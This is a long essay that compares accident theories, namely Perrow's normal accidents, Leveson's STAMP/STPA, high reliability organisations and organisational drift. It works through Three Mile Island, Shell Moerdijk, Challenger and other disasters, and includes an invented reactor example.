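The operators could have discovered their mistake from several other signs. The drain pipe from the relief valve was hot, but the valve had been leaking for weeks, which could also have heated the pipe. The computer's printouts fell an hour and a half behind, and so many alarms were sounding that the operators had to turn some off. They read an on-line temperature as 230 degrees when the delayed printout gave 285. Perrow suspects they misread it because the higher figure did not fit what they believed. They blamed a sudden spike in pressure on a faulty instrument, which was reasonable because other instruments were faulty that morning.

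About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived noticed the leak the others had missed, and closing a second valve on the same line stopped it. Perrow believes that without this person, the whole core could have melted and broken through the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. He says that over half of it did melt. *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, puts the amount at about half and reports damage to all the fuel. Little radioactivity escaped. The NRC estimates that the two million people nearby received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 from a chest X-ray.

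According to Three Mile Island Alert (TMIA), a local watchdog group, the accident would have been a minor inconvenience if the relief valve had closed, the operators had noticed it was open, or they had left the injection pumps alone. This account fits Perrow's definition of a system accident well, but it also fits the view that someone should have told the operators not to interfere with the pumps.

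### What "normal" means

Perrow uses "normal" to mean inherent in the system, not frequent. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he writes. A well-run plant may operate for decades without a system accident, but in his view this shows only that the wrong combination of failures has not yet occurred.

His early forecasts were bolder. In the 1981 article he counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents in American nuclear power before Three Mile Island and expected about sixteen more in the next five years. The forecast is hard to check because he included near accidents.

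By 2001 Perrow had also concluded that catastrophes are much harder to produce than accidents. In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The American government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same potential for disaster, none of which led to a similar one. A catastrophe also requires the right wind or a spark, and many people nearby who have had no warning. The explosion at Flixborough in England in 1974 wrecked a chemical plant and part of the town, but it happened on a Saturday, when few workers were in and many residents were out shopping. Perrow suggests this luck may be one reason people in power keep building risky systems.

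### Who should be in charge

A tightly coupled system needs central command, because when a process moves fast and allows only one sequence of steps, somebody with a view of the whole system has to decide and everyone else has to carry out the decision at once. If the system is also complex, the people closest to the equipment need the freedom to depart from the rules, because they are best placed to understand an odd combination of small failures. Perrow thinks it may be impossible for an organisation to have both central command and local discretion.

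The pressurizer rule shows the difficulty. It let the operators act quickly without debate and was sound in most situations, but that morning it was wrong, and following it helped destroy the core. If the operators had been free to ignore the rule whenever they thought best, they might have saved the core that day but damaged the pipes on another. Perrow found that risky systems usually had too much central control, which designers and managers tend to favour anyway. He saw no clear solution except extensive redesign, which would reduce efficiency.

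### Abandon, scale back or redesign

Perrow thinks better management cannot prevent system accidents, so he concludes that society should abandon some systems with great potential for catastrophe, scale others back sharply, and redesign others to be more linear and more loosely coupled. The book's closing passage, reproduced in CAIDA's *normal accidents*, adds a category of systems that governments should regulate "regardless of the imperfections of regulation".

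Some of his proposals are modest. He saw no engineering reason to put pools of spent nuclear fuel on top of power plants, where a loss of power could cause an accident in them. He also wanted dangerous plants moved away from cities, and owners made to pay for the risks they impose. He suggested in 1981 that a propane truck in a city should carry enough insurance to cover an explosion that destroys a few office and apartment buildings. His case against nuclear power depended partly on the availability of alternatives. Reactors then supplied about 12 per cent of American electricity, and he argued that the country had more than twice as much non-nuclear capacity idle outside peak hours.

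A technology's place on the chart therefore justifies abandoning it only if the potential catastrophe is large enough to outweigh the benefits and there is a tolerable substitute. Somebody could accept everything Perrow says about reactors and still prefer them to coal. Perrow allowed in 2001 that engineers might eventually find ways to make nuclear plants highly reliable.

### Where the four features fit

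Some of the four features that Yudkowsky and Soares take from reactors fit Perrow's two variables better than others. Speed belongs to coupling, because a fast process cannot be put on hold until someone attends to it. Narrow margins also belong to coupling, but less neatly, because by slack Perrow mostly means spare supplies, equipment and people, not the distance to a physical limit such as prompt criticality. Complications belong to complexity, because they are the hidden or unplanned interactions that operators fail to recognise.

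Perrow's theory does not properly account for self-amplification. His list for complexity includes feedback loops, but he does not distinguish loops that shrink a deviation from loops that enlarge it, or model their strength. A research reactor that damps its own power surge and a Chernobyl-type reactor in which boiling raises power would both count as having feedback. Nothing on his lists corresponds to k, so nobody can use them to calculate whether a disturbance will die out or how long people have to stop it.

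However, Perrow's theory can explain an accident without a runaway, such as the one at Three Mile Island. Tight coupling leaves people less time to respond, and complexity makes them take longer to notice and understand what is wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island had two hours, which was ample time to close a valve, but they misunderstood the plant's condition throughout.

### Vague terms and unheeded warnings

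Andrew Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), objects that Perrow's concepts are too poorly defined to settle which accidents the theory covers. Perrow lists signs of complexity and tight coupling but gives no rule for weighing them. If a system has many feedback loops but excellent instruments, two careful readers could place it in different cells.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), add that Perrow rates whole industries when he should rate designs. For instance, he classes space missions as tightly coupled, although spacecraft designers deliberately use conservative, loosely coupled designs. The paper also quotes a footnote in which Perrow admits that he may have inferred coupling and complexity partly from a rough idea of how often system accidents occurred. If he did, his chart cannot also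 be evidence that those properties cause accidents. Scoring particular designs before looking at their accident records would avoid this problem.

Their manufacturing example is weaker. They object that Perrow ranks manufacturing low on the chart although refineries and chemical plants have many accidents, but he lists chemical plants separately, among the complex, tightly coupled systems. He also predicts only system accidents, so a high accident total in a simple industry such as mining does not contradict him.

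That defence leaves the theory with few accidents to explain. Hopkins also makes this complaint, and Perrow largely concedes it. He writes that component failure accidents are vastly more common, and that none of the famous disasters after 1984 that he reviewed, including Chernobyl, was truly a system accident. He blames preventable accidents on pressure to produce, on investigators with an interest in blaming operators, and on companies that pass the cost of their risks to the public. The political scientist Scott Sagan extended the theory by stressing the limits of human reasoning and the rivalry between groups within organisations. Perrow welcomed this, but Hopkins answers that such additions replace the theory instead of expanding it.

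In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), Hopkins disputes Perrow's main example. He argues that management failures, particularly in passing on information, readily explain the accident. He adds that Perrow wanted to shift blame away from front-line operators, and that a management explanation does this equally well.

Much of the evidence for Hopkins's view is in Perrow's own article. In September 1977, eighteen months before the accident, the relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio. The operators cut back the injection there too, but they found the faulty valve in time. Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* credits one of them, Mike Derivan, with recognising the problem. He also had more leeway than the crew at Three Mile Island, since Davis-Besse was running at only about 9 per cent of its capacity.

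Engineers at Babcock and Wilcox, which had built both reactors, then proposed warning every plant with the same equipment. Their memo stalled in the customer service department. When a colleague finally asked the department's manager about it at the water cooler, the manager replied offhandedly that there was no problem, and the colleague could not tell which problem he meant. Separately, Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, had written a report describing how such an accident could unfold. The NRC received it in 1977 and the manufacturer in 1978, but neither passed the warning on to the operators.

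Perrow had answered this criticism twenty years before Hopkins published it. He wrote that such signals become warnings only in retrospect. American utilities were sending the NRC about 2,000 reports of significant events a year, and nobody had a reasonable system for analysing them. The lesson of Davis-Besse was not obvious either. The manufacturer's experts debated the memo for months because some of them feared that leaving the injection on would overfill the pressurizer. The company sent out the new instructions after Three Mile Island. Perrow reports that another plant followed them a few months later with dangerous results, and that the company then revised them back towards the old ones.

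The last point is Perrow's best, because it shows that even a well-delivered warning might have caused a different accident. But it does not support his claim that nobody could have prevented this one. He calls Michelson's report "remarkably prescient", so at least one person had anticipated the interaction. If "unanticipated" means only that the operators did not anticipate it, managers could have changed that by passing on what others already knew. Hopkins therefore better explains why the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979. Perrow also makes the general claim that some other combination of failures would eventually have caused an accident at even a careful company. That claim needs support from more than one accident, and critics dispute whether any safety record could count against it.

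## Accidents as a loss of control: Leveson's systems approach

Engineers can use Perrow's theory to decide which technologies to distrust, but not which valve to move or which instruction to rewrite. Leveson wanted a theory that engineers could use to design systems, and she based it on her view of safety as a control problem. She named her model STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Her book on the approach, *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), updates ideas that aerospace engineers pioneered in the 1950s.

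Leveson calls the limits a system must stay within "constraints". One might be that the pressure in a reactor never exceeds a certain value, and another that nearby towns have a plan for a toxic leak. Both a stuck valve and a wrong instruction can break a constraint.

Leveson rates a risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints, whereas safety engineers usually rate it by how likely a failure is and how bad its results would be. If a plant can overheat in two minutes and its shutdown takes five, the risk is high by her definition, however rarely the plant has overheated.

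### The control loop

Driving behind a lorry illustrates the parts of a control loop. The driver is the controller, and her beliefs about the gap and the two speeds are her process model. Pressing the brake pedal is the control action, the brakes are the actuator, and the car's motion is the controlled process. Her eyes are the sensor, and what she sees is the feedback she uses to update her beliefs. If a computer drives the car, the process model is a set of stored values.

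A wrong process model can cause an accident even when every part works. On a dark road, the driver may mistake a stationary lorry for a moving one and brake too late, even though her brakes work properly. Correct feedback can also cause an accident if it arrives late. Someone in a shower with a long pipe turns the tap towards hot, feels no change, turns it further, and gets scalded when the hot water arrives.

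Real systems have many levels of control loops. Managers control operators through training and instructions, and learn from reports whether these work. Regulators control companies through rules and inspections. Managers and regulators also have process models, and a manager who wrongly believes that a crew knows how to restart a plant may cause as much trouble as a faulty gauge. Leveson also counts policies and shared values as controls, because they limit what people do.

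### STPA on a reactor that heats itself

Leveson used this model to develop System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards. She and John Thomas explain it in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). A team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. It then draws the control structure, lists the control actions that would be unsafe, and works out how each could occur.

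Take an invented chemical reactor that runs at 80 °C. Its reaction gives off heat, and cooling water carries the heat away. Without cooling, the reactor would at first warm by 1 °C a minute. The reaction also releases twice as much heat for every 10 °C that the temperature rises, so the warming speeds up. The time to reach a temperature T is

time = 14.4 × (1 − 2^(−(T − 80)/10)) minutes

| Temperature | Time after the cooling stops |
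|---|---|
| 90 °C | 7.2 minutes |
| 100 °C | 10.8 minutes |
| 110 °C | 12.6 minutes |
| 120 °C | 13.5 minutes |

The first ten degrees take more than seven minutes and the last ten take less than one.

The loss to prevent is an explosion, and the vessel bursts at 120 °C. Suppose the cooling system can remove at most four times the heat that the reaction releases at 80 °C. The reaction releases that much at 100 °C, so above this temperature the reactor keeps heating up even with the cooling valve wide open. The hazard is therefore a temperature above 100 °C. If the cooling stops, full cooling has to take effect within 10.8 minutes, and this limit brings speed and margin into the analysis.

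For the control structure, let a computer set the cooling valve according to a thermometer. An operator watches the readings, hears an alarm if the temperature gets too high, and can work the valve by hand. In *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, Leveson lists four kinds of unsafe control action, and each has an example here:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The valve closes and nobody reopens it |
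| Given when harmful | The computer opens the valve wide while the reactor is cold and chemicals are still flowing in; the reaction stalls, and the chemicals accumulate and later react all at once |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The operator reopens the valve after the reactor has passed 100 °C |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The operator goes back to normal cooling at 95 °C, when the reaction still releases nearly three times the heat that normal cooling removes |

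The team then asks how each could happen. For example, the operator might reopen the valve too late. The thermometer sits in a thick steel sleeve, so its reading is two minutes behind. The operator needs three minutes to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong and act, and the water takes another minute to have an effect, so the total response time is six minutes.

An alarm at 90 °C comes too late, even though the vessel can stand another 30 degrees. The reactor passes 90 °C after 7.2 minutes, and the water arrives after 13.2. By then the temperature is about 116 °C and the reaction is releasing about three times the heat that full cooling can remove. The vessel bursts, although the thermometer, the alarm, the operator and the valve all perform to specification.

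The reactor has to trigger the alarm within 4.8 minutes, by which time it has reached about 86 °C. An alarm at 85 °C is just early enough, because the reactor is then at 98 °C when the water arrives. The designers could also use a faster thermometer or let the computer restore the cooling automatically. Better still, they could limit the amount of chemicals so that the reactor could never reach 120 °C, even without cooling.

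Now suppose a supplier changes the catalyst and the reaction releases twice as much heat at every temperature. Full cooling can then keep up with the reaction only up to 90 °C, which the reactor reaches in 3.6 minutes. With a response time of six minutes, no alarm setting is low enough, so the plant is no longer safe even though its control equipment has not changed.

STPA prompts the team to ask how late a control action can come and still work, but a chemist has to do this arithmetic. The answer will be wrong if the chemist is wrong about the reaction.

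### The explosion at Shell Moerdijk

On the evening of 3 June 2014, operators at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands were restarting a unit after replacing the catalyst pellets in its two reactors. They had to warm the reactors by circulating hot ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone from the designers to the operators believed would not react with the pellets. Leveson analysed the resulting accident using the Dutch Safety Board's report and CAST, the version of her method for accidents that have already happened.

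The liquid was meant to keep the pellets wet and carry heat away. But the flow of nitrogen that helped spread it was too low, and in the last hour the flow of liquid to the second reactor twice fell almost to zero, leaving patches of pellets dry. There, ethylbenzene reacted with barium chromate in the pellets. The heat could not escape, so the reaction grew hotter and faster until the copper oxide in the pellets also began to react and gave off gas. The reactor had too few thermometers to detect the hot spots.

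The gas should have left through a vent to the flare, where the plant burned off its waste gas. But at 22:16 a vessel that separated gas from liquid became too full, and a safety device closed the vent to keep liquid out of the flare, which also trapped the gas. At about 22:47 the pressure began to climb steeply, rising from 7 bar to at least 93 within about two minutes. The temperature alarms sounded 23 seconds before the reactor burst. A separation vessel exploded 20 seconds later. Debris landed 800 metres away, and two people were injured.

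The reactor could therefore withstand a thirteenfold rise in pressure, which gave about two minutes to respond. The emergency system for lowering the pressure would have taken half an hour, and an operator had to start it by hand. Its designers had compared that response time with the wrong reaction, a runaway they expected to reach about 74 °C and a few bar.

Leveson's account of the operators is the most useful part of her analysis. The unit went through this kind of restart only once every three or four years, and neither the panel operator nor his team leader had done one before. The work instructions omitted the heating rate of 30 °C an hour specified in Shell's design data, so the crew and a process engineer agreed on 50. The screens displayed temperatures but not how fast they were rising. When the panel operator thought the unit was warming too slowly, he added more heat. Alarms kept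 sounding, as they had during earlier restarts. These decisions made sense to the people involved because they believed the liquid was harmless, though an investigator could list them as errors.

People further up had the same process model. *Hydrogenation Reactor Catastrophic Failure* (Marsh, 2023) reports that a 1977 test had shown that ethylbenzene did not react with the original catalyst. Shell tested a new catalyst in 1999 and 2000, but mainly for normal production and not for start-up. In 2011 the manufacturer changed its process, which left far more of a chromium compound in the catalyst pellets. It listed the new composition on a safety sheet without pointing out the change, and in its 2014 risk screening Shell assumed that the properties were the same. A sister plant at Nanhai in China had already had a runaway hundreds of degrees hotter than Shell's estimates, but nobody revised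 the estimates.

KIVI, the Dutch engineers' professional institute, reports that Shell safety engineer Marion den Hollander later said the company had left this reaction out of its runaway tests because it considered the liquid inert. That belief weakened the plant's relief valves, alarms, written instructions and staff training all at once, which makes it a common-cause failure of safeguards that looked separate. In 2019 a Dutch court ruled that Shell had not taken sufficient measures to prevent such an incident and fined it €2.5 million, according to NL Times' *Shell fined €2.5 million for Moerdijk explosion* (2019).

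Leveson writes that none of the physical controls failed until the vessels burst. This is probably too simple, because the vent may not have worked as intended. It had already closed once that night and reopened. She attributes the reopening to an automatic controller in one passage and to manual action in another. After the vent closed again, it stayed shut, and the Dutch Safety Board could not explain why. Leveson suggests examining the software, whereas Marsh says that the operator did not reset the vent. If the controller should have reopened it, then something did fail. The unexpected reaction and the undersized pressure relief would have been dangerous either way.

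### Designing against system accidents

Perrow could call Moerdijk a system accident, because several problems interacted in a way the operators did not understand, and a safeguard against one danger made another worse. But the process was tightly coupled only at the end. The vent had been shut for half an hour before the pressure rose sharply, which was long enough for somebody to reopen it.

In a 2009 article, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues agree with Perrow that complexity and tight coupling make systems harder to control, and that redundancy can add to the complexity. They think he is too pessimistic because engineers can instead remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the coupling. Shell could have warmed the reactors with a liquid it had tested on the new pellets, let the control system limit the heating rate, or provided another way out for the gas.

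The article also criticises high reliability theory, which studies organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, for confusing reliability with safety. The safety device at Moerdijk reliably closed the vent when the liquid rose too high, which trapped the gas. A more reliable device would have trapped it too. A plant that often shuts down unnecessarily is unreliable, but it may still be safe.

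Leveson's disagreement with Perrow is partly about hindsight. She says the vent "seems like a predictable design flaw", since the designers wanted to keep liquid out of the flare but also needed gas to reach it. When people made similar remarks about the warnings that went unheeded before Three Mile Island, Perrow replied that such things look obvious only afterwards. Leveson warns investigators against judging operators by what was learned after an accident, and designers deserve the same caution. *Analysis of Shell Moerdijk Accident by Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes* (Horng, 2019) later applied STPA to Moerdijk, but an analyst who already knows that the reactor burst cannot show that Shell would have found the danger by using STPA beforehand.

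Leveson does propose a precaution Shell could have taken. A company should record in its hazard analysis the assumptions on which safety depends, then watch for changes that undermine them. If Shell had recorded the assumption that ethylbenzene does not react with the catalyst, it would have had a reason to repeat the test whenever the catalyst changed. This would have helped only if somebody had noticed the change on the supplier's safety sheet.

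### The comparison with HAZOP

The chemical industry's usual method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. *PHAs* (Miller and Lakhani, 2025) describes it as a structured team exercise that uses guide words to consider how a process might deviate from its design. For the cooling pipe of the invented reactor, a team would consider "no flow" and ask what could cause it and what would follow. This is a good way to find a blocked pipe. A good team might also notice that the alarm leaves too little time, but the guide words do not directly prompt them to check this.

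Leveson says that few scientific comparisons of STPA and HAZOP exist, and that many compare experienced HAZOP teams with people new to STPA. She considers the best so far to be a study by Jamal and colleagues (2022) of a system for removing carbon dioxide at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, a qualified team had carried out a HAZOP that produced 436 actions, mostly about interlocks, alarms, procedures and conditions such as "no flow". The plant later had a hydrogen fire. The HAZOP had missed one contributing factor, the need to close a gas supply valve when a reactor called the methanator shut down.

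A separate team then applied STPA to the same system. Its members knew nothing about the fire and could use only information from before the plant opened. The team had less than half as many people and less than half as much time as the HAZOP team, and knew the system less well. Both teams found ordinary failures such as a blocked valve. Only the STPA team identified the causes of the fire and the corrective actions that the company adopted afterwards. It also found gaps in the automation's logic, conflicts between controllers, and operators' mistaken assumptions about what the automation would do.

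This is a good result for STPA, and it was right not to tell the team about the fire. But the comparison covers only one system, where HAZOP was already known to have missed something, so STPA could not have done worse than HAZOP on the fire. A fairer test would also include plants where a HAZOP had caught a serious flaw, to see whether an STPA team caught it too. Leveson also doesn't say how many recommendations the STPA team made, and finding the right one means less if a company would have had to pick it out from a thousand others.

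### Analysts, probabilities and evidence

Leveson's complaint about inexperienced STPA teams implies that the results depend on who does the analysis. The diagram of the control structure does too. She had to infer much of the diagram for Moerdijk, and she admits it "almost surely does not match the structure within Shell". She argues that this matters little, because somebody at Shell must have had each responsibility. Her argument is reasonable after an accident, when the investigator knows which process went wrong. But a team working before any accident won't look for unsafe actions in a loop it left out of its diagram.

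STPA also doesn't produce probabilities, so a company that can afford to fix only one of two hazards can't use it to find out which is more likely. Leveson answers that the usual calculations treat errors as random and independent to make the mathematics feasible, whereas bad decisions and mistaken requirements are neither. Moerdijk supports her argument, because if someone had asked Shell's engineers in 2013 for the probability of a reaction between ethylbenzene and the catalyst, they would have given a worthless figure close to zero. This is a good reason to distrust some probabilities, but companies still have to set priorities, and where they have plenty of data on a part such as a pump, they should use it.

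Much of the evidence for STPA comes from people who helped to develop it or work closely with those who did. Thomas, who wrote the handbook with Leveson, appears to be a co-author of the fertiliser study. Another comparison, *Systems Thinking Applied to Automation and Workplace Safety* (Peper, 2017), is an MIT thesis supervised by John Carroll, one of Leveson's co-authors on the 2009 article. The findings may still be right, and the inventors of a method are often the first to test it. But some of the outside support is only opinion. A columnist in JPT, an oil industry magazine, believes that STPA would have prevented the Bhopal disaster and that a typical HAZOP would not, but nobody can check this.

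The European Commission's research centre had analysts apply four methods to the Moerdijk explosion (JRC, 2018). Leveson, who did the CAST analysis, wrote that in dozens of evaluations the method had given much more useful information than others. Two of the other analysts asked for proof. One of them granted that a CAST analysis could be broader, but said that the other three methods gave users a diagram that was easier to understand. Leveson listed the length of the results as a drawback. When CAST was applied to an Asiana Airlines crash at San Francisco, some members of the American accident investigation board objected to the number of recommendations.

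Her claims about cost have varied. In *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, Leveson (2024) told an audience that the new methods were "orders of magnitude less expensive". In 2026 she wrote only that STPA had been cheaper in comparisons in other industries, and that researchers still needed to compare its cost with HAZOP's.

STAMP is harder to test than STPA. Leveson writes that all accidents have the same root cause, a control structure that was inadequate to prevent them. No accident could contradict this, since any accident shows that the controls were inadequate. Perrow's theory has a similar weakness, because he can say that any safe plant has not had its accident yet. But an STPA team lists the dangers before anything goes wrong, so other people can later check what it missed.

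## Organisations as the cause: high reliability and gradual drift

Perrow doubted that an organisation could combine central command with the freedom to depart from orders. In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that seemed to do both, and Karl Weick soon joined them. These organisations ran hazardous operations that should have had disasters by Perrow's reasoning but hardly ever did. The group called them high reliability organisations. Other researchers started with disasters and traced how the people involved had moved towards them over months or years, usually without noticing.

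### Landing aircraft on a ship

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, described flight operations on two American aircraft carriers, the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*. They had followed the ships under four captains, from California to the South China Sea. They also studied air traffic control and Pacific Gas & Electric, a Californian utility. In the 1987 article, they named the utility's power grid as the case, but Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, names its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

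A jet lands on a carrier by hooking a cable stretched across the deck. Four engines below deck control how hard the cable pulls, and sailors set each one by hand for the weight of the incoming aircraft. If they set an engine for too heavy an aircraft, the cable can tear the hook out, and if they set it for too light a one, the jet can roll off the end of the deck into the sea. On a busy day the teams make 600 to 1,000 settings. Two stations repeat each setting while as many as a dozen people around the ship listen, and experienced listeners mainly wait for anything that doesn't fit the routine. By April 1987 the *Enterprise* had caught 250,000 landings, which took about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong one.

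The researchers, who had expected formal orders and salutes, found officers from different units arguing over the next day's flights in person and by phone, and appealing to a superior only when they were stuck. On the flight deck, where events moved too fast for anyone to consult the chain of command, even the lowest-ranking sailor had a duty to halt operations if he saw danger. His superiors often congratulated him in public if he was right, and nobody punished him if he was wrong. Roberts describes the general pattern as deference to expertise: senior people decide in routine periods, and whoever knows most about the problem decides in an emergency.

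Weick argued that a shared culture resolves Perrow's dilemma. People who learn the same culture, largely through stories about past mistakes, can act independently and still do what the commander would have wanted. They need less supervision because they agree on what matters.

Such a culture requires constant training. Almost the whole crew of a carrier changes every forty months, so nearly everyone on board is both learning a job and teaching one. Rochlin and colleagues think this turnover helps, because newcomers keep questioning routines that a settled crew would stop noticing. The researchers also saw the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's preparation to save money, which forced the crew to finish training during a demanding exercise. The crew succeeded, but the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. This is the closest the study comes to an experiment, because it shows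 the effect of a change in training on the same ship.

Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed the findings into five habits, which they collectively called mindfulness. People in these organisations treat small failures as signs of larger problems, distrust simple explanations, watch everyday operations closely, prepare to recover from errors they did not foresee, and defer to the people with the most expertise rather than the most seniority.

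Air traffic control achieves its safety record partly by other means. Controllers keep planes miles apart, well away from the limit. Rochlin and colleagues contrast this with aircraft carriers, which operate close to the limit. SINTEF notes that when traffic gets heavy, spare controllers come over to help a busy colleague watch it. Perrow could fairly say that the distance between planes is slack, which his theory recommends.

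### Choosing cases by their success

Roberts concedes that most research in the field "still selects on the dependent variable", meaning researchers pick organisations because they are safe and then look for what they have in common. Ten safe organisations might all train constantly. But if nine out of ten organisations that had disasters trained just as hard, training explains very little, and researchers who visit only the safe ones can't find this out.

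Visitors also cannot easily tell a useful practice from a leftover one. Roberts retells a story, probably invented, about an American artillery crew on the eve of the Second World War. Whenever the gun fired, one man stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched. Nobody knew why until a veteran explained that he was holding the horses. A researcher who found the crew unusually safe might have listed the clenched fist among its safety practices.

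A good record is stronger evidence of safety when the organisation has had more chances to fail. If each setting of the arresting gear had three chances in a million of destroying an aircraft, a ship would get through a million settings without a loss only about one time in twenty, so the true risk on the *Enterprise* was probably lower. Diablo Canyon had begun commercial operation only in 1985. By the same standard, three years without a meltdown would show only that its meltdown rate was probably below one a year.

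The researchers also studied parts of organisations. Flight operations and navigation are separate tasks on a carrier, and a ship can evidently excel at the first and still run aground. The *Enterprise* did so on Bishop Rock, off San Diego, around the time of the fieldwork. Rochlin and colleagues mention the accident in a footnote and suggest that the Navy may have contributed to it by combining two exercises into one.

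A reliable organisation can also become unreliable very quickly. In 2001 the American submarine *Greeneville*, with civilian guests aboard, surfaced beneath a Japanese training ship off Hawaii and sank it, killing nine people. The sonar operator and the flight control technician had not questioned their commander, although their jobs required them to. APSF (2003), the newsletter of a foundation for anaesthesia patient safety, concluded that the submarine had gone from high to low reliability within hours. If so, high reliability describes how people are behaving at the moment, and a hospital or power company has to maintain it continually.

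### Turner's incubation period

By 1978, the British sociologist Barry Turner had read the reports on 84 accidents and found that somebody had nearly always known about the danger. In his account, a disaster begins while everybody still thinks conditions are normal. During what he called the incubation period, events that contradict the accepted beliefs about safety pile up, and people overlook them, misread them or explain them away. Then a dramatic event, such as an explosion, makes the old beliefs impossible to hold. After the rescue, people hold an inquiry and revise their rules.

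SINTEF applies this to a railway accident in Norway. The state railways had a policy of fitting automatic train control to every line with remotely controlled signals by 1995. Such a system can stop a train that leaves a station against a red signal. In 1993 managers moved the money for one of these lines, the Røros line, to other uses, at first for one year and then repeatedly in the years that followed. The traffic safety manager warned top managers at two meetings in 1995 and sent memos in 1996 and 1997. On 4 January 2000 two trains collided at Åsta on that line, and nineteen people died. Automatic train control would probably have stopped one of the trains before it left the station area.

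The former managing director told the inquiry that he could not remember receiving the memo and had believed the line was safe. Fatal railway accidents had long been falling, and 1996 and 1997 had been very good years, which supported his belief. But these figures covered the whole railway, so they were a poor guide to the risk on one line where a collision was possible but rare. In 1997 the railways also dropped a rule that the driver and the conductor must each check the exit signal before departure, leaving the check to the driver alone. The railway inspectorate refused to accept the change, but the railways made it anyway. A second check might have prevented the collision, though nobody can know. The railways decided to restore the rule in 2001.

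### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

At Åsta, those who warned of the danger failed to persuade the people at the top. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a case in which the engineers themselves had gradually come to accept the danger.

The space shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and rubber rings about as thick as a pencil sealed the joints between them. Hot gas was never supposed to damage these rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it did. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, found that a ring could lose much more rubber and still seal, and that there was a second ring behind it. They classed the damage as an acceptable risk. When later flights came back with damaged rings, the engineers compared the new damage with what they had already accepted.

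Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a breach of a safety norm because no disaster has followed. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she reported that people had mostly followed the rules, including NASA's procedure for flying with a known risk. She had expected to find managers who knowingly broke the rules to keep to the schedule.

Officials at the time interpreted damage to the rings as evidence of a safety margin. On one flight, the damage had reached a third of the depth at which rings failed in tests, and officials called this a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, objected that the designers had allowed for no damage at all. The damage therefore meant that something was wrong with the joint, and nobody understood it well enough to predict how deep the next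 burn would go.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast in Florida, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 12 °C, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers. *Challenger* broke apart the next morning, 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

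The engineers were right, but they made a poor case. They compared only the flights on which rings were damaged. Since this had happened at 24 °C as well as at 12 °C, temperature seemed to matter little. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have seen damage on all four launches below 18 °C and on only three of about twenty warmer ones. They left out the half of the data they needed by looking only at failures, as the Berkeley group did by looking only at successes.

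### Rasmussen's three boundaries

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen offered a general explanation of why this happens to capable people. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) places all the ways of doing a job available to a workforce inside a space with three boundaries, which can be pictured as a triangle. At the first boundary, the work costs so much that the company fails. At the second, the staff have more to do than they can bear. The third is the limit of safe operation, beyond which accidents happen.

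People constantly vary how they work, because no instruction covers every detail and they try small changes to see what works. Rasmussen compares this variation to the random motion of molecules in a gas. But managers steadily push the work away from high cost, and staff push it away from heavy effort. Both pressures move it towards the limit of safe operation. Safety campaigns counter them only while somebody keeps the campaigns going.

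People also feel cost and effort every day, but they usually can't see the limit of safe operation. It is especially hard to see in systems with several layers of defence, because a crew that neglects one layer sees no effect as long as the others hold. Each layer can therefore decay unnoticed, and whether one person's shortcut is safe then depends on shortcuts other people have taken elsewhere.

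The invented reactor from the discussion of Leveson's method shows how this uses up a margin. If its cooling stops, full cooling has to take effect within 10.8 minutes. The thermometer lags by two minutes, the operator needs three, and the water takes one more. Suppose the plant opens with an alarm at 82 °C, which the reactor reaches 1.9 minutes after cooling stops. The water takes effect at 7.9 minutes, with nearly three minutes to spare. Over the next few years, three people each make one sensible economy.

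| Change | Spare time |
|---|---|
| None: the plant as it opened | 2.9 minutes |
| A supervisor raises the alarm to 84 °C because it keeps going off on hot days | 1.3 minutes |
| A manager gives the operator a second reactor to watch, so he needs four minutes instead of three | 0.3 minutes |
| A maintenance planner has the valve serviced half as often, and it opens half a minute more slowly | 0.2 minutes too late |

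Any one of these changes would have left more than a minute to spare. Together they make the plant unable to survive a loss of cooling, though it runs exactly as before and costs less. Nobody decided to operate without a margin, and nobody saw the combined effect of the changes because different people were responsible for alarms, staffing and maintenance.

Rasmussen's real example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British car ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 after sailing with her bow doors open, killing 193 people. He maps decisions made by several groups. The shipyard had added weight, the people who handled freight and passengers had made decisions that led to excess loads, and managers had moved the ship to Zeebrugge and kept the crew under time pressure. Each group was trying to save money or time in its own part of the business. SINTEF adds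 that the company had turned down several requests for an alarm on the bridge to warn of open doors, although a sister ship had already sailed with its doors open.

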